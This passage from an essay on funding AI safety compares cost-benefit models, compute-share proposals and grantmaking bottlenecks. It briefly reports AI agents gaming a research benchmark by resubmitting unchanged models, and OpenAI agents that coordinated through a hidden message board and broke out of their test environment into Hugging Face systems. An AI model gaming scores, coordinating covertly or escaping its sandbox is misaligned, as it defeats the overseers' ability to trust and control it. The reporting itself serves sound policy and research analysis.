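Nobody knows the right values, so Jones also ran 10 million simulations with values drawn at random, including a danger anywhere between 0 and 2 percent. Optimal spending in the model averaged 8.1 percent of GDP. It was at least 1 percent of GDP in about 65 percent of the simulations and zero in 33 percent, mostly where the danger was small and spending was ineffective. Starting from the baseline, optimal spending falls to zero if the danger is cut to 0.1 percent, or if either *φ* or *ξ* is reduced to a fifth of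 its value.

### Counting all ten years of the cost

These recommendations look too high when one compares their full cost with their benefit. The table uses Jones's results, a GDP of $85,000 per person, and a value of $10 million per life.

| Case | Recommended share of GDP each year | Fall in risk | Cost per person over the whole period | Value of the fall in risk per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
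| Baseline | 15.8% | 1% to 0.67% | $134,000 | $33,000 |
| Half the danger | 8.3% | 0.5% to 0.39% | $71,000 | $11,000 |
| Twice the danger | 23.2% | 2% to 1.20% | $197,000 | $80,000 |
| Money can remove only a fifth of the danger | 5.9% | 1% to 0.93% | $50,000 | $7,000 |
| Danger arrives in 5 years | 16.9% | 1% to 0.78% | $72,000 | $22,000 |
| Danger arrives in 20 years | 10.2% | 1% to 0.62% | $173,000 | $38,000 |

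The cost exceeds the benefit in every row, which can't be true at the best level of spending. The cause seems to be a mismatch of units. Jones measures the value of life in units of one year's consumption, but measures spending as a share of everything people earn before the danger arrives. If the danger is ten years away, the formula counts only a tenth of the cost.

Counting the whole cost changes the recommended spending as much as making the danger ten times smaller would. The recommended 15.8 percent therefore applies to a danger of 10 percent, and the recommended 8.3 percent to a danger of 5 percent. At a danger of 1 percent, the recommended spending in the baseline is zero, because even the first dollar brings only about 40 cents of benefit. The danger would have to exceed about 2.4 percent for any spending to pay for itself. By a rough calculation, the recommended spending would also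 be zero in more than four-fifths of the simulations.

Jones's general point still holds, since a danger of 5 or 10 percent would justify enormous spending. But the claim that a 1 percent danger is enough depends on how much the first few billion dollars reduce it. Jones sets *ξ* by considering the effect of spending a whole year's GDP, about $31 trillion. The function is then almost linear for small sums, and the first $100 billion lowers a 1 percent danger by only about 0.001 percentage points, a reduction worth $38 billion.

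This is pessimistic if some useful measures are cheap. Cotton-Barratt's model of research, in which people solve the easy problems first, implies that early money achieves far more than later money. If the first $100 billion reduced a 1 percent danger by a tenth, the benefit would be $3.4 trillion, or 34 times the cost. The most important assumption is therefore how much the first dollars achieve, and neither the price of a life nor the Covid comparison provides evidence about that.

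In slides from August 2025, Jones says that spending $100 billion a year on prevention is straightforward to justify. Over ten years that would cost $1 trillion, so to be worth it, the spending would have to lower the chance of extinction by about 0.03 percentage points. That sounds modest, since it is 3 percent of a 1 percent danger, but Jones also calls the willingness-to-pay argument incomplete without an answer to "how effective is mitigation".

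### Where the probabilities come from

Jones uses 1 percent as a cautious figure because AI researchers give higher ones in surveys. In a 2023 AI Impacts survey of more than 2,500 people who had published in leading AI venues, the median estimate of existential risk was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the question, and the means were above 10 percent.

Forecasting tournaments give lower figures. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 experts and "superforecasters" (people with proven records of accurate prediction), who exchanged arguments and had incentives to be accurate and persuasive. According to Digital Watch's *Why are superforecasters more optimistic than experts on the AI apocalypse?*, the median superforecaster put the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 at 0.38 percent, and the median AI expert at 3 percent. For a catastrophe short of extinction,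 the figures were 2.1 and 12 percent.

The next table converts several estimates into a risk per decade, assuming for simplicity that this risk is the same in every decade. The last two columns apply Jones's baseline to each estimate, first with the cost as Jones counts it, then with all ten years included.

| Source of the estimate | Estimate | Risk over the next decade | Spending, as Jones counts the cost | Spending, with the full cost |
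|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | 0.38% by 2100 | 0.05% | Nothing | Nothing |
| AI experts in the same tournament | 3% by 2100 | 0.4% | 6% of GDP | Nothing |
| Toby Ord, a philosopher | 10% over 100 years | 1% | 16% of GDP | Nothing |
| AI researchers, 2023 survey | 5% | 5%, if it all falls in this decade | 33% of GDP | 8% of GDP |

The danger is probably not equal in every decade, because it depends on when very capable AI arrives. If an expert who puts the risk at 3 percent by 2100 expects such AI within ten years, most of that risk falls in this decade, and the model would justify some spending even at full cost. Disagreement about timing can therefore matter as much as disagreement about the total risk.

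The survey figures are also open to doubt. Shulman and Thornley note that in an earlier edition, researchers' answers changed implausibly when the questions were reworded slightly. Lashkari, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, lists biases that could affect the answers in *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”*, such as overconfidence and giving too much weight to vivid dangers. Lashkari also quotes Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American association of AI researchers, who complained that many of the questions take an existential-risk perspective. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that some critics think the whole subject draws attention away from harms that AI already causes, such as discrimination.

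Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* checked forecasts on the 38 questions that had answers by mid-2025 and found that superforecasters and experts had been about equally accurate. This result gives no reason to prefer either group's estimate of the probability of extinction. Even if one group had been more accurate, skill at predicting events three years ahead may not carry over to predictions about the end of the century.

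*Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports the Forecasting Research Institute's newest survey on AI risks, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026. Both experts and superforecasters thought that a major harmful event caused by AI was more likely than not by 2050. Such an event could fall far short of extinction, so this probability doesn't belong in Jones's formula. It still matters for prevention because the formula leaves out the benefit of avoiding smaller disasters. A safeguard that stops an AI-assisted epidemic from killing a million people is valuable even if humanity was never at risk of extinction.

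### Cheap measures and future generations

Shulman and Thornley also use ordinary cost-benefit analysis, but they start from a list of measures instead of a general formula. Their package for the United States would cost less than $400 billion over ten years. It includes prototype vaccines, wastewater monitoring for new pathogens, steps to make nuclear war less likely, and research on AI safety and governance. They believe it would lower the chance of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points, where a global catastrophe is an event that kills at least 5 billion people.

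They then make a series of cautious assumptions:

1. At least five in every nine people die in such a catastrophe, so the package saves at least 181,500 American lives on average.
2. At $7 million each, the lowest value the Department of Transportation uses, these lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
3. The government pays at the start, but the benefit arrives only after ten years. Discounting the benefit by 7 percent a year leaves $646 billion.

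The benefit is still more than 1.5 times the cost, and $517 billion of it goes to Americans who are already alive. With figures that Shulman and Thornley consider more realistic, including a risk reduction of 0.5 percentage points, the benefit is over 20 times the cost.

Shulman and Thornley present a cost-benefit policy as an alternative to an argument from longtermism, the view that the long-run future matters a great deal. On this argument, if the loss of all future generations would be overwhelmingly bad, governments should accept extreme sacrifices for tiny reductions in the risk of extinction. They might have to raise taxes steeply, cut pensions and medical care, and pay researchers not to work on any technology that posed even a small danger. Voters would reject such a programme. Shulman and Thornley argue that voters would accept a cost-benefit policy, and that it would reduce existential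 risk by almost as much.

The argument shows that someone can support spending much more to prevent catastrophes without valuing people who don't yet exist. But it depends heavily on the assumption that the package would reduce the risk by 0.1 percentage points. To make this figure plausible, Shulman and Thornley ask readers to imagine a large set of worlds that fit everything we know about our own, and claim that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. The figure rests on their judgment rather than a measurement. It also makes spending more than 20 times as effective per dollar as Jones's baseline does, which is why the package passes the test despite reducing the risk so little.

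The case for the AI spending is weaker than the case for the package as a whole. Shulman and Thornley allow up to $10 billion for AI safety and governance over the decade, out of about $320 billion in itemised costs, and don't estimate how much that spending would reduce the risk. Donors expect to give $1.85 billion in 2026, and at that rate they would give more than $10 billion within six years without any government money. The calculation therefore supports public spending on preventing catastrophes in general, but it doesn't show that AI prevention is still short of money.

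The pandemic measures also have better evidence behind them, because there is a record of past pandemics and no comparable record of AI catastrophes. By one estimate, Covid cost the United States $16 trillion in total, and pandemics that bad happen about once a century. Lowering the yearly chance of another by 0.2 percentage points would be worth $32 billion a year, more than the measures would cost.

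### A break-even sum

A simpler calculation finds how much the spending would have to reduce the danger to be worthwhile, without estimating the danger itself or the effect of the spending. The United States has 340 million people. At $10 million each, their lives are worth $3,400 trillion. The $1.85 billion expected from donors for 2026 therefore pays for itself if it lowers the chance that all Americans die by about 1 in 1.8 million.

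For someone who thinks the danger is 1 percent, the present level of giving is justified if it removes only about one part in 18,000 of that danger. For a superforecaster who puts the danger at 0.38 percent, it must remove about one part in 7,000. Even people who find an AI catastrophe very unlikely can therefore accept this spending, provided they think the work has some small effect.

Many other projects can pass the same test. Cutting the risk by 1 in 1.8 million saves as many expected lives as saving 185 Americans for certain. About 41,000 people die on American roads each year, so a $1.85 billion road programme would pass if it prevented half a percent of one year's deaths. Vaccines against possible pandemics and measures against nuclear war could also pass easily. A government choosing among these projects has to compare how much each achieves per dollar, which a break-even calculation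 doesn't show.

The calculation also can't show that the spending works. It gives only how much a project must reduce risk to be worth its cost, and that threshold is the same whether or not the project is any good. In an online discussion of Jones's paper, *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (an OOM, or order of magnitude, is a factor of ten), one reader asked how much risk reduction a dollar buys, and pointed out that many people who work on AI risk accuse others in the field of making it worse. If a project speeds up dangerous capabilities and raises the chance of extinction by 1 in 1.8 million, it does $1.85 billion of damage on top of its cost.

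The $3,400 trillion figure is based on the assumption that extinction is exactly as bad as the sum of the individual deaths. In *Existential AI risk*, the economist Chevalier (2025) uses spending on asteroid defence to test whether Americans act as if they believed this, since an asteroid could also kill everyone. Chevalier generously puts American spending at $3 billion, and guesses that it lowered the chance of an impact that wipes out the US population by about 1.2 in 100,000 over ten years. That implies a value of only about $0.75 million per American life, a tenth of what Jones's method would suggest. At that value, the break-even point for AI rises from 1 in 1.8 million to about 1 in 138,000, which is still low.

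Voters may care less about extinction than the number of deaths implies, or they may find tiny probabilities hard to judge. Chevalier thinks judging the probability will be harder for AI, because nobody can calculate the chance of an AI catastrophe the way astronomers can calculate an asteroid's path. In September 2025 Chevalier noted that the President and Congress had kept money for asteroid defence in their 2026 budgets while cutting spending on AI risk.

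Asteroid defence also shows why countries spend too little on prevention. An American mission that deflects an asteroid protects people everywhere, but countries other than the United States and the members of the European Space Agency contribute almost nothing. A method that keeps advanced AI under control would also protect people everywhere. Counting the benefits to everyone on Earth would justify more spending, but each government has a reason to wait for others to pay.

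### Taking compute from customers or from research

Jones compares prevention with everything else people could buy. Gan imagines an 18-month period in which AI advances from automating all programming to outperforming the best human experts at nearly everything. It compares two ways a frontier company could find more compute for safety during that period, which are taking it from customers and taking it from capability research. At the start, the company gives 50 percent of its compute to capability research, 45 percent to customers and 5 percent to safety research.

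In the model, danger rises with capability, partly because dangerous models are in use for longer and partly because training each stronger model is risky. Safety research builds up knowledge that reduces all later danger by the same proportion. Half of this learning happens without dedicated compute, for example when staff study models already in use. The other half grows with the square root of safety's share of compute, so quadrupling the share only doubles that half.

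A regulator then tries to make a catastrophe as unlikely as possible while limiting customers' losses and delays. In the main case, customers can lose at most 11.5 percent of the value of the services they would have received over the 18 months, or about two months' worth, and no advance can arrive more than 12 months late. Without intervention, the chance of catastrophe is 75 percent.

| Policy | Chance of catastrophe |
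|---|---|
| No change | 75% |
| Safety gets a constant 14.8% of compute, taken from customers | 58% |
| Safety gets more early and less later, taken from customers | 51% |
| The same, but the company may also cut capability research | 50–51% |

Doing more safety work early helps because early knowledge protects against all the danger that follows. Customers also lose less early on, when models are weaker and the company has fewer chips. Safety therefore starts with more than a third of all compute and returns to 5 percent about halfway to the final level of capability. If the chance of catastrophe starts at 25 percent, the same approach lowers it to 14 percent. In both cases, the policy removes roughly half of the danger that would otherwise build up.

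Cutting capability research helps little in the main case, but it can help a lot when the regulator will ask for a larger sacrifice. If the regulator lets customers lose 69 percent of their services, also allowing research cuts lowers the chance of catastrophe from 30 percent to between 15 and 21 percent. Each further chip taken from customers hurts them more because they have fewer left, while the harm from slowing research doesn't grow in the same way.

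Which source is cheaper also depends on what happens to the research chips after the 18 months. If customers can use them immediately, they lose a lot when slower research delays the handover, so the safety compute should come from customers' share. If customers can't use them, they lose little from the delay, and some of the safety compute should come from research too. The company's current split of compute also matters. In Gan's model, research is the cheaper source once its share exceeds 64 percent. In the first half of 2026, at least 73 percent of Anthropic's spending on compute went to something other than paying customers, which suggests that Anthropic should find extra safety compute by slowing capability research. But the 73 percent includes free users and some safety work, so research's true share could be below 64 percent.

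The fall from 75 to 51 percent follows from Gan's assumptions, so it isn't evidence that safety research works. Gan set the productivity of that research so that a 12-month pause would lower the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 40 percent. Both numbers come from the AI Futures Project, which offered them "for the sake of example". Gan also assumes that the danger ends after the 18 months. In a version of the model where it continues, a constant customer-funded share that meets the same 11.5 percent limit leaves the chance of catastrophe at 99 percent. Gan acknowledges that the numbers describe one scenario and aren't estimates.

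Gan's model addresses a different question from Jones's. It places no value on lives, and Gan chose the 11.5 percent limit as a policy setting. The model can therefore help in deciding how to use a given sacrifice, but not how large the sacrifice should be.

### Minimum shares

AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that the American government might require each frontier company to use at least 70 percent of its compute for outside customers and 25 percent for safety, which would leave at most 5 percent for capability research. This is nearly the opposite of Gan's main case, which takes the compute for safety from customers and leaves capability research at 50 percent. The project wants customers to have more compute so that companies can keep earning money while their research slows down.

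The proposal uses publication to discourage companies from relabelling capability research as safety research. Auditors would check that a company had published its results and, with some exceptions, its code, so they would not have to judge whether an experiment was really about safety. A company that spent its safety share on capability research would bear the whole cost and share the benefit with its competitors. The project would start with a minimum share of around 5 percent, low enough that little would be lost if companies misused all of it, and raise it once the rules worked.

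In the long run, the project prefers a limit on risk itself, such as a ceiling of 1 percent existential risk per month for each company. Independent assessors with the same access as employees would estimate the risk. The project admits that this ceiling is enormous by the standards of aviation, where the American regulator allows a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight-hour. It also warns that companies would put pressure on the assessors and that a hostile government could misuse their judgments. Minimum shares are cruder but would be easier for officials to enforce fairly.

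Others have proposed spending a fixed share on safety without using a model to calculate it. Gan reports that Bengio and others called in 2024 for at least a third of AI research and development budgets to go to safety and ethical use. OpenAI's 20 percent pledge was also a round number. These shares can't be compared directly, because each is a fraction of something different. At Anthropic's rate of spending in the first half of 2026, a third of research and development would be about $6.5 billion a year, and a quarter of compute and infrastructure costs would be about $4.5 billion. The 6 percent of research compute that Anthropic estimates it now uses for safety costs less than $1.1 billion a year.

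| Standard | What it asks for | What it rests on |
|---|---|---|
| Jones | At least 1% of American GDP a year in most cases | The value of a life, a danger of around 1%, a guess about what a year's GDP would achieve, and a cost that leaves out most of the ten years |
| Shulman and Thornley | Up to $400 billion over ten years, including up to $10 billion for AI | The value of a life and a judgment that the package cuts the risk by at least 0.1 points |
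| Break-even sum | $1.85 billion, if it cuts the risk by 1 in 1.8 million | The value of a life alone |
| Gan | About 15% of a company's compute, or over a third early on | The AI Futures Project's example and a chosen limit on customers' losses |
| AI Futures Project | 25% of a company's compute, after a trial at 5–20% | Judgment about the danger and about what auditors can enforce |
| Bengio and others, 2024 | A third of research and development budgets | Judgment about priorities |

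One clear advantage of a fixed share is that people can agree on it without agreeing on the probability of catastrophe. Gan's model, which compares 13 possibilities for how safety research might work, offers some support for this. The possibilities include cases where the research is unproductive or its results don't carry over to stronger models. In the main case, a regulator who fixes the shares before knowing which possibility is true does almost as well as one who knows. The difference is at most 0.15 percentage points in ten of the 13.

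In the other three, safety work also makes models more capable, and the difference can reach 5.9 points. The extra capability makes up for some of what customers lose, so a regulator who knew about it would demand more safety work. Much safety research has this side effect, including training on human feedback. A fixed share is therefore most likely to be wrong for the kinds of safety work that companies have the strongest commercial reasons to do.

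## Whether more spending would lower the risk

A company that raised its safety share from 6 to 25 percent would lower the risk only if it had enough useful work for the extra compute. Donors also need to know what the next dollar would achieve (its marginal effect), which can differ greatly from the average effect of earlier spending. Suppose a field's first $100 million lowered the chance of a catastrophe by 1 percentage point, and its second $100 million, which went to weaker projects, lowered it by 0.1 points. The average is 0.55 points per $100 million, but a donor with a third $100 million should expect 0.1 points or less. Later money can also achieve more than earlier money, if the earlier money trained people who make later projects possible.

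### Too few people or too little money

A 2026 essay on the blog The Counterfactual argues that AI safety research can't absorb billions of dollars, because only a few thousand people work on AI risk. If there are 3,000 of them, the $1.85 billion that donors expect to give in 2026 comes to over $600,000 per person. Some of that money buys compute or covers several years, but the figure still suggests that the field is shorter of people than of money.

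Grantmakers, the people who find and judge projects, may be scarcest of all. The essay estimates that there are 30 to 60 of them in AI safety. Coefficient Giving's technical safety team gave away $140 million in 2025 with three investigators, or about $47 million each. At that rate, 40 grantmakers could distribute everything donors expect to give in 2026. Manifund instead gives part-time grantmakers, called "regrantors", their own budgets. Its 13 regrantors gave away $2 million in 2025, and at that rate the field would need about 12,000 of them to distribute the 2026 total.

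The difference comes mostly from the size of the grants. Coefficient Giving granted Resolution $160 million, more than its technical team's total for 2025. But a large grant leaves the recipient to find researchers and managers, who are in short supply. Small grants take more of the funder's time per dollar but can reach people a foundation has never heard of. Manifund argues that many people's first $100,000 of grants will do more good than a professional's last $100,000, because each person knows of a few good projects that others have missed.

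How much hiring more grantmakers would help depends partly on how many good projects are waiting for money. Peter Favaloro, who made technical safety grants at Open Philanthropy, wrote that a lack of grantmakers had held the work back, but also that staff who looked for missed opportunities found surprisingly few excellent projects ready to fund. In 2025, Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research* offered about $40 million over five months, and substantially more if the applications were good enough. According to 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety*, grantmakers sometimes devise a project themselves and then look for someone to run it, so hiring more of them could also increase the number of projects to fund.

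The best evidence that the field can use more money comes from Julian Hazell, a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, quoted in The Counterfactual. Hazell's team tripled its staff in a year and made about three times as many grants, and its members think the grants did about as much good per dollar as before. If so, the marginal effect of spending hardly fell even as spending rose steeply. However, the team was judging its own grants soon after making them. The result also might not last, because the new staff may have been clearing a backlog of good projects that the smaller team had no time to examine.

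Money can also bring in experienced people. The essay suggests hiring senior researchers away from capability research, where it says most earn $500,000 to $1 million a year. Hiring 200 of them at $1 million each would cost $200 million a year and add a third to McAleese's 2025 count of technical safety staff. Their departure would also slow capability research, unless their old employers replaced them. The essay says that the field also needs operations managers, recruiters and fundraisers, but that nearly every training programme produces researchers. Governments compete for some of the same people. Berger says that the American and British safety institutes have struggled to keep staff, according to TNW's *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (2026).

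The essay proposes spending billions on mass media and politics instead, because those industries already have experience spending such sums. Barack Obama's 2012 campaign cost $1.1 billion, and a film like *Barbie* costs $200–300 million to make and market. *The AI Doc*, the field's biggest film so far, sold only about 64,000 tickets in American cinemas. The spending would aim to make voters care more about AI, which they ranked near the bottom of 30 issues in one 2026 poll.

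A large budget does not guarantee results, as the technology industry's own political committee shows. Leading the Future started with over $100 million, but Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*, found it struggling less than three weeks before the November elections, with no new donations in the latest quarter. They attribute its troubles to voters wanting AI regulation. This is encouraging for safety campaigners, but it also suggests that heavy spending on advertising may be unnecessary when voters already agree with the message and can achieve little when they don't.

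### Buying research from AI systems

If a shortage of experienced people limits safety research, donors may be able to pay for AI agents instead. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, tested how well agents do one kind of safety research. They chose ten failures, such as lying under pressure, agreeing with a user's mistakes and making up facts, that existing tests can measure in small open models. For each failure, five agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours.

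Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one chip and sent it to a separate program for scoring. The agent then posted the result for the others to see and tried again. The agents never saw the test questions, and a method did not pass if it clearly damaged the model's general abilities. The best methods reduced all ten failures. They also worked on a test whose scores the agents had not been trying to improve, and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

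Twenty-eight researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety had up to eight hours each to develop an idea. They produced 30 ideas covering seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Starting agents with a human idea made no difference. An agent cost about $4 an hour in model use, so five agents working for 48 hours cost $960, not counting chips for training. Eight hours of one researcher's time cost $1,200.

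The comparison gives the agents an advantage, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The researchers could not test and revise their ideas, whereas the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts, some of which will have scored well by luck. The agents also cheated in 2.4 percent of the attempts, mostly by resubmitting an unchanged model to try for a better score, though none of those attempts became a reported method. Even so, scores kept rising as the agents made more attempts, so extra effort does improve results on failures that have a good test.

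Many important failures can't be tested quickly on a small model. Some may appear only in more capable models, or only during tasks that last for days. An agent that can try a new method every half hour on a small model might then need days for each attempt. Chen and colleagues worry that safety would improve more slowly than capabilities in that case, because capability researchers can get feedback more easily.

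AI systems are also much worse at deciding what to study. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could pick the better of two AI-written proposals for safety research. Experienced safety researchers scored the proposals, discussed their disagreements and revised their scores. The test used 92 pairs for which the researchers had strong preferences. The best model, Fable 5, picked the proposal the researchers preferred 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Baig and colleagues estimate that human researchers would pick it 77 percent of the time.

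With only 92 pairs, luck could move the model's score by about ten points either way, so the model may be no better than guessing. The test also treats the researchers' preferences as correct, and a whole field can favour the wrong projects. But if the preferences are right, following the model instead of a human researcher would be expensive for funders. Suppose the better proposal in each pair would do 10 units of good and the worse one 1 unit. Over 100 pairs, the model's choices would produce 640 units and a human researcher's would produce 793, or 24 percent more for the same money.

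Models have similar trouble when they write proposals. In *IdeaTaste* (2026), six models wrote more than 90,000 research proposals in four fields, using only the literature available in 2025. The proposals covered much the same topics and methods as the human papers published in 2026, but rarely the same concrete plans. Experts who didn't know which work came from AI thought the AI proposals fell furthest behind human work in their chance of success. The proposals whose ideas appeared in no human paper did worst, so the models probably weren't finding opportunities that people had overlooked.

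These results suggest that people should keep choosing the problems for now. *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench*, by the pseudonymous writer frmsaul (2026), proposes building many more tests for safety tasks, so that agents can do the measurable work while people decide which measurements matter.

The prospect of cheaper AI labour could also be a reason for donors to save their money for later. The Forethought podcast episode *How Philanthropy Might Help Us Reach Better Futures* (2026) discusses spending philanthropic money on AI labour during an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI would rapidly improve AI. A donor who waits might get far more research per dollar, but the research could come too late to make the first dangerous models safer.

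Donors whose wealth is in AI shares could also lose it while they wait. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Austin Chen (2026) asked how likely frontier companies are to lose something like 80 percent of their value or revenue within two years. One of about five commenters reported an AI model's estimate of 10 percent but would have guessed higher. Chen suspects that Moskovitz and Tallinn, two of the field's largest donors, are heavily exposed to AI as well.

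A 10 percent chance of such a crash lowers the expected value of a donor's AI shares by 8 percent. That is a weak reason to hurry, since spending too fast on poor projects could easily waste more. Another commenter thought a crash might matter less because money for safety would be worth much less if one happened. This is plausible if AI progress has stalled, but recipients would still suffer if they had hired staff expecting donations to keep rising.

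### Paying for what companies would do anyway

A grant lowers risk only if it funds work that wouldn't otherwise happen. Customers want models that don't invent facts or obey instructions hidden in a web page, so companies will pay to fix those faults whether donors help or not. In a second experiment, Chen and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 5 an early version of Opus 4.8, which hadn't yet been through most of Anthropic's usual alignment training, and asked it to reduce all ten failures at once. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 raised the early version's score to 65 percent. The released version had reached 72 percent through Anthropic's own training. A donor who paid outsiders to reduce those failures in Claude would mostly have funded work that Anthropic was already doing.

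Such a grant can even increase capability research. Suppose a donor gives $10 million for reliability work that a company would otherwise have spent $8 million on. The company saves $8 million. If it divides that money as Anthropic divides its research compute, it puts 6 percent back into safety and the rest into capability research. Safety work then rises by about $2.5 million and capability research by about $7.5 million, three times as much.

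This objection is much weaker for work that companies have little reason to do, or can't credibly do themselves. The best example is the outside investigation of the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. According to TNW, the agents had coordinated through a hidden message board before they reached systems outside their test environment. OpenAI could have studied this alone, but the public would have had less reason to trust the result. A grant from Coefficient Giving had already paid for a team at Redwood Research with the right skills, so OpenAI could ask that team to investigate.

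Companies can also add to what donors provide. Thinking Machines' *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offers outside researchers up to $50,000 in computing credits to study the safety of open-weight models. The maximum is fifty times the usual $1,000 from Anthropic's programme for outside researchers. Such credits may allow a donor's grant for salaries to support more research.

### When safety research speeds up capabilities

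Training on human feedback is the standard example of safety research that advanced capabilities, since it helped turn text predictors into products. One can estimate the harm from such a side effect by estimating how much the lost time would have lowered the risk. In Gan's example, a 12-month pause lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 40 percent, or by about 0.7 percentage points a week. If a project brings dangerous capabilities a week closer, and losing a week does as much harm as gaining one does good, the project must lower the chance by 0.7 points to offset the lost week. For someone who thinks a year's pause would lower the chance by only half a point, the project must lower it by about 0.01 points.

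Few prevention projects bring capabilities anywhere near a week closer. One that contributes a thousandth of a year's progress brings them about nine hours closer. A company might also have found the same method soon afterwards, so that the project only made the progress happen earlier. The objection that prevention research also advances capabilities is therefore strongest against general training methods that every company will adopt, and weak against a study of how to detect sabotage by one model.

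The methods of Chen and colleagues raise the same worry, because agents that can improve a safety score can also improve a coding score. But frontier companies already use agents this way, so they would probably learn little from a published safety version. As frmsaul points out, these companies are automating more and more capability tasks with measurable results, and some data companies sell tasks for this purpose.

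Donors can also look for projects that mainly benefit safety. Thinking Machines suspects that skills such as detecting intruders and strengthening systems mostly help defenders, while exploiting flaws and avoiding detection mostly help attackers. It invites researchers to test whether training can improve the defensive skills while barely improving the offensive ones. If the two prove hard to separate, funding cyberdefence through more capable models will be riskier.

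### The dispute over interpretability

Money and talent can also go to research that looks valuable but leads nowhere. The sharpest dispute is over mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out step by step how a model computes its answers. In the comments on *Dan Braun's Shortform* (Braun 2026), Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research called this research "probably pretty bad for the AI safety field overall". His complaint is about opportunity cost, meaning the other work that the same people could have done.

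The loss could be large, because interpretability accounted for 28 percent of the safety papers in the conference count, while AI control, Redwood's own speciality, accounted for less than half a percent. If the field is short of talented researchers, a popular but unproductive subject sets it back more than the subject's grants suggest. Shlegeris also thinks that an air of ambition made the research worse, and wishes that people had taken a more practical approach sooner or been more careful about claiming progress.

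Braun had begun the exchange by praising researchers who took on ambitious problems and failed. Braun thinks jobs and grants reward safer choices, so the typical researcher isn't ambitious enough. A funder who backs ten long shots should expect most to fail, and the failures alone don't show that the decisions were bad. Shlegeris accepts this in some cases, and is glad that people tried the theoretical work of the Alignment Research Center (ARC). They disagree about whether interpretability looked promising enough at the time to justify having so many people work on it.

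Some interpretability grants also produced tools that people use. In July 2023, Manifund's regrantors gave $25,000 to Joseph Bloom, an independent researcher, and $2,500 to a project called Neuronpedia. Bloom released a widely used software library and now leads work on model transparency at the UK AI Security Institute. Google DeepMind and Anthropic use Neuronpedia's tools. These results rebut the charge that nothing came of the research. They don't rebut Shlegeris's objection, because widely used tools may still have done less for safety than other work would have.

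### Judging a single grant

One way to judge a grant in advance is to multiply the value of success by how much the grant raises the chance of success. Coefficient Giving does this for some of its work outside AI. *Giving Tuesday* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces an example about the Jones Act, which limits shipping between American ports to American vessels. Coefficient Giving wants each dollar in this part of its work to produce at least 1,000 units of benefit on its own scale. By that standard, it would spend $1.7 million for a 1 percent chance of repealing the law ten years early, which implies that early repeal is worth about 170 billion units. For someone who puts the chance at 0.1 percent, the same standard justifies spending only $170,000.

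Evaluating a programme that trains safety researchers takes a longer chain of estimates. The table shows two invented cases. In both, half the participants end up in safety jobs, so the two would look identical in an annual report.

| Input | Hopeful case | Doubtful case |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the programme | $2 million | $2 million |
| Participants | 40 | 40 |
| Participants who take jobs in AI safety | 20 | 20 |
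| Those who would have done so anyway | 8 | 16 |
| Years that each of the others stays | 5 | 2 |
| Extra years of safety work | 60 | 8 |
| Programme cost per extra year | $33,000 | $250,000 |

The hopeful programme is more than seven times as cost-effective, entirely because of two inputs that the programme can't observe directly at the time. If employers have a fixed number of posts, even the hopeful estimate may be too high, because each graduate who gets a job displaces another applicant and the gain is only the difference in quality between them. The Counterfactual reports that people move from one fellowship to the next because programmes employ nobody to find them permanent work. If that is common, paying for job placement or new research posts would achieve more than paying for another training place.

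The model also does not estimate the effect on risk. A donor would have to add an estimate of how much one year of a new researcher's work lowers the chance of a catastrophe, and there is no record from which to calculate that. The model is therefore more useful for comparing training programmes with each other than with, say, a political campaign.

Funders can also look back at what their grants achieved. Manifund's best example is Timaeus, a research organisation that started with $143,000 from its regrantors in August 2023. Timaeus later merged with Resolution, which won the $160 million grant from Coefficient Giving. Manifund treats its early grant like a stake in a start-up and calculates that the stake has grown 53-fold, to $7.6 million, which is more than the $5.2 million the whole regranting programme has cost.

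The $7.6 million measures how much another funder was willing to pay, and Coefficient Giving could be wrong about Resolution. Resolution has also had little time to produce research with the money. If Manifund takes credit for part of the $160 million, Coefficient Giving can't also take credit for all of it without counting the same work twice.

Manifund acknowledges that it is showing its successes, and argues that a few of them can prove the programme's value because a few large successes are supposed to pay for many failures. Comparing one success with the cost of the whole programme deals with part of the selection problem, since it allows for every other grant to have failed, but it doesn't account for luck. If a programme made 50 grants of $100,000, each with a 1 percent chance of growing 53-fold and otherwise worth nothing, it would return an average of 53 cents per dollar, which is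 a bad use of money. It would still have a 40 percent chance of at least one success, which would be worth $5.3 million and seem to repay the whole $5 million. If ten funders ran such programmes, about four could publish a story like Manifund's, and donors would hear less from the other six.

A grant also deserves less credit for a project's success if other funders would have paid for the project. Manifund is less excited about the $335,000 it gave Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive scheming, because Apollo already had $2 million from others. Its $38,000 for ChinaTalk, a publication that covers Chinese technology, probably mattered more, because ChinaTalk was running part-time on $35,000 a year and had no other outside funding. Donors could learn more by comparing successful applicants with those a funder only just rejected. If the rejected projects found money elsewhere and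 did equally well, the funder's grants added little.

### Research or delay

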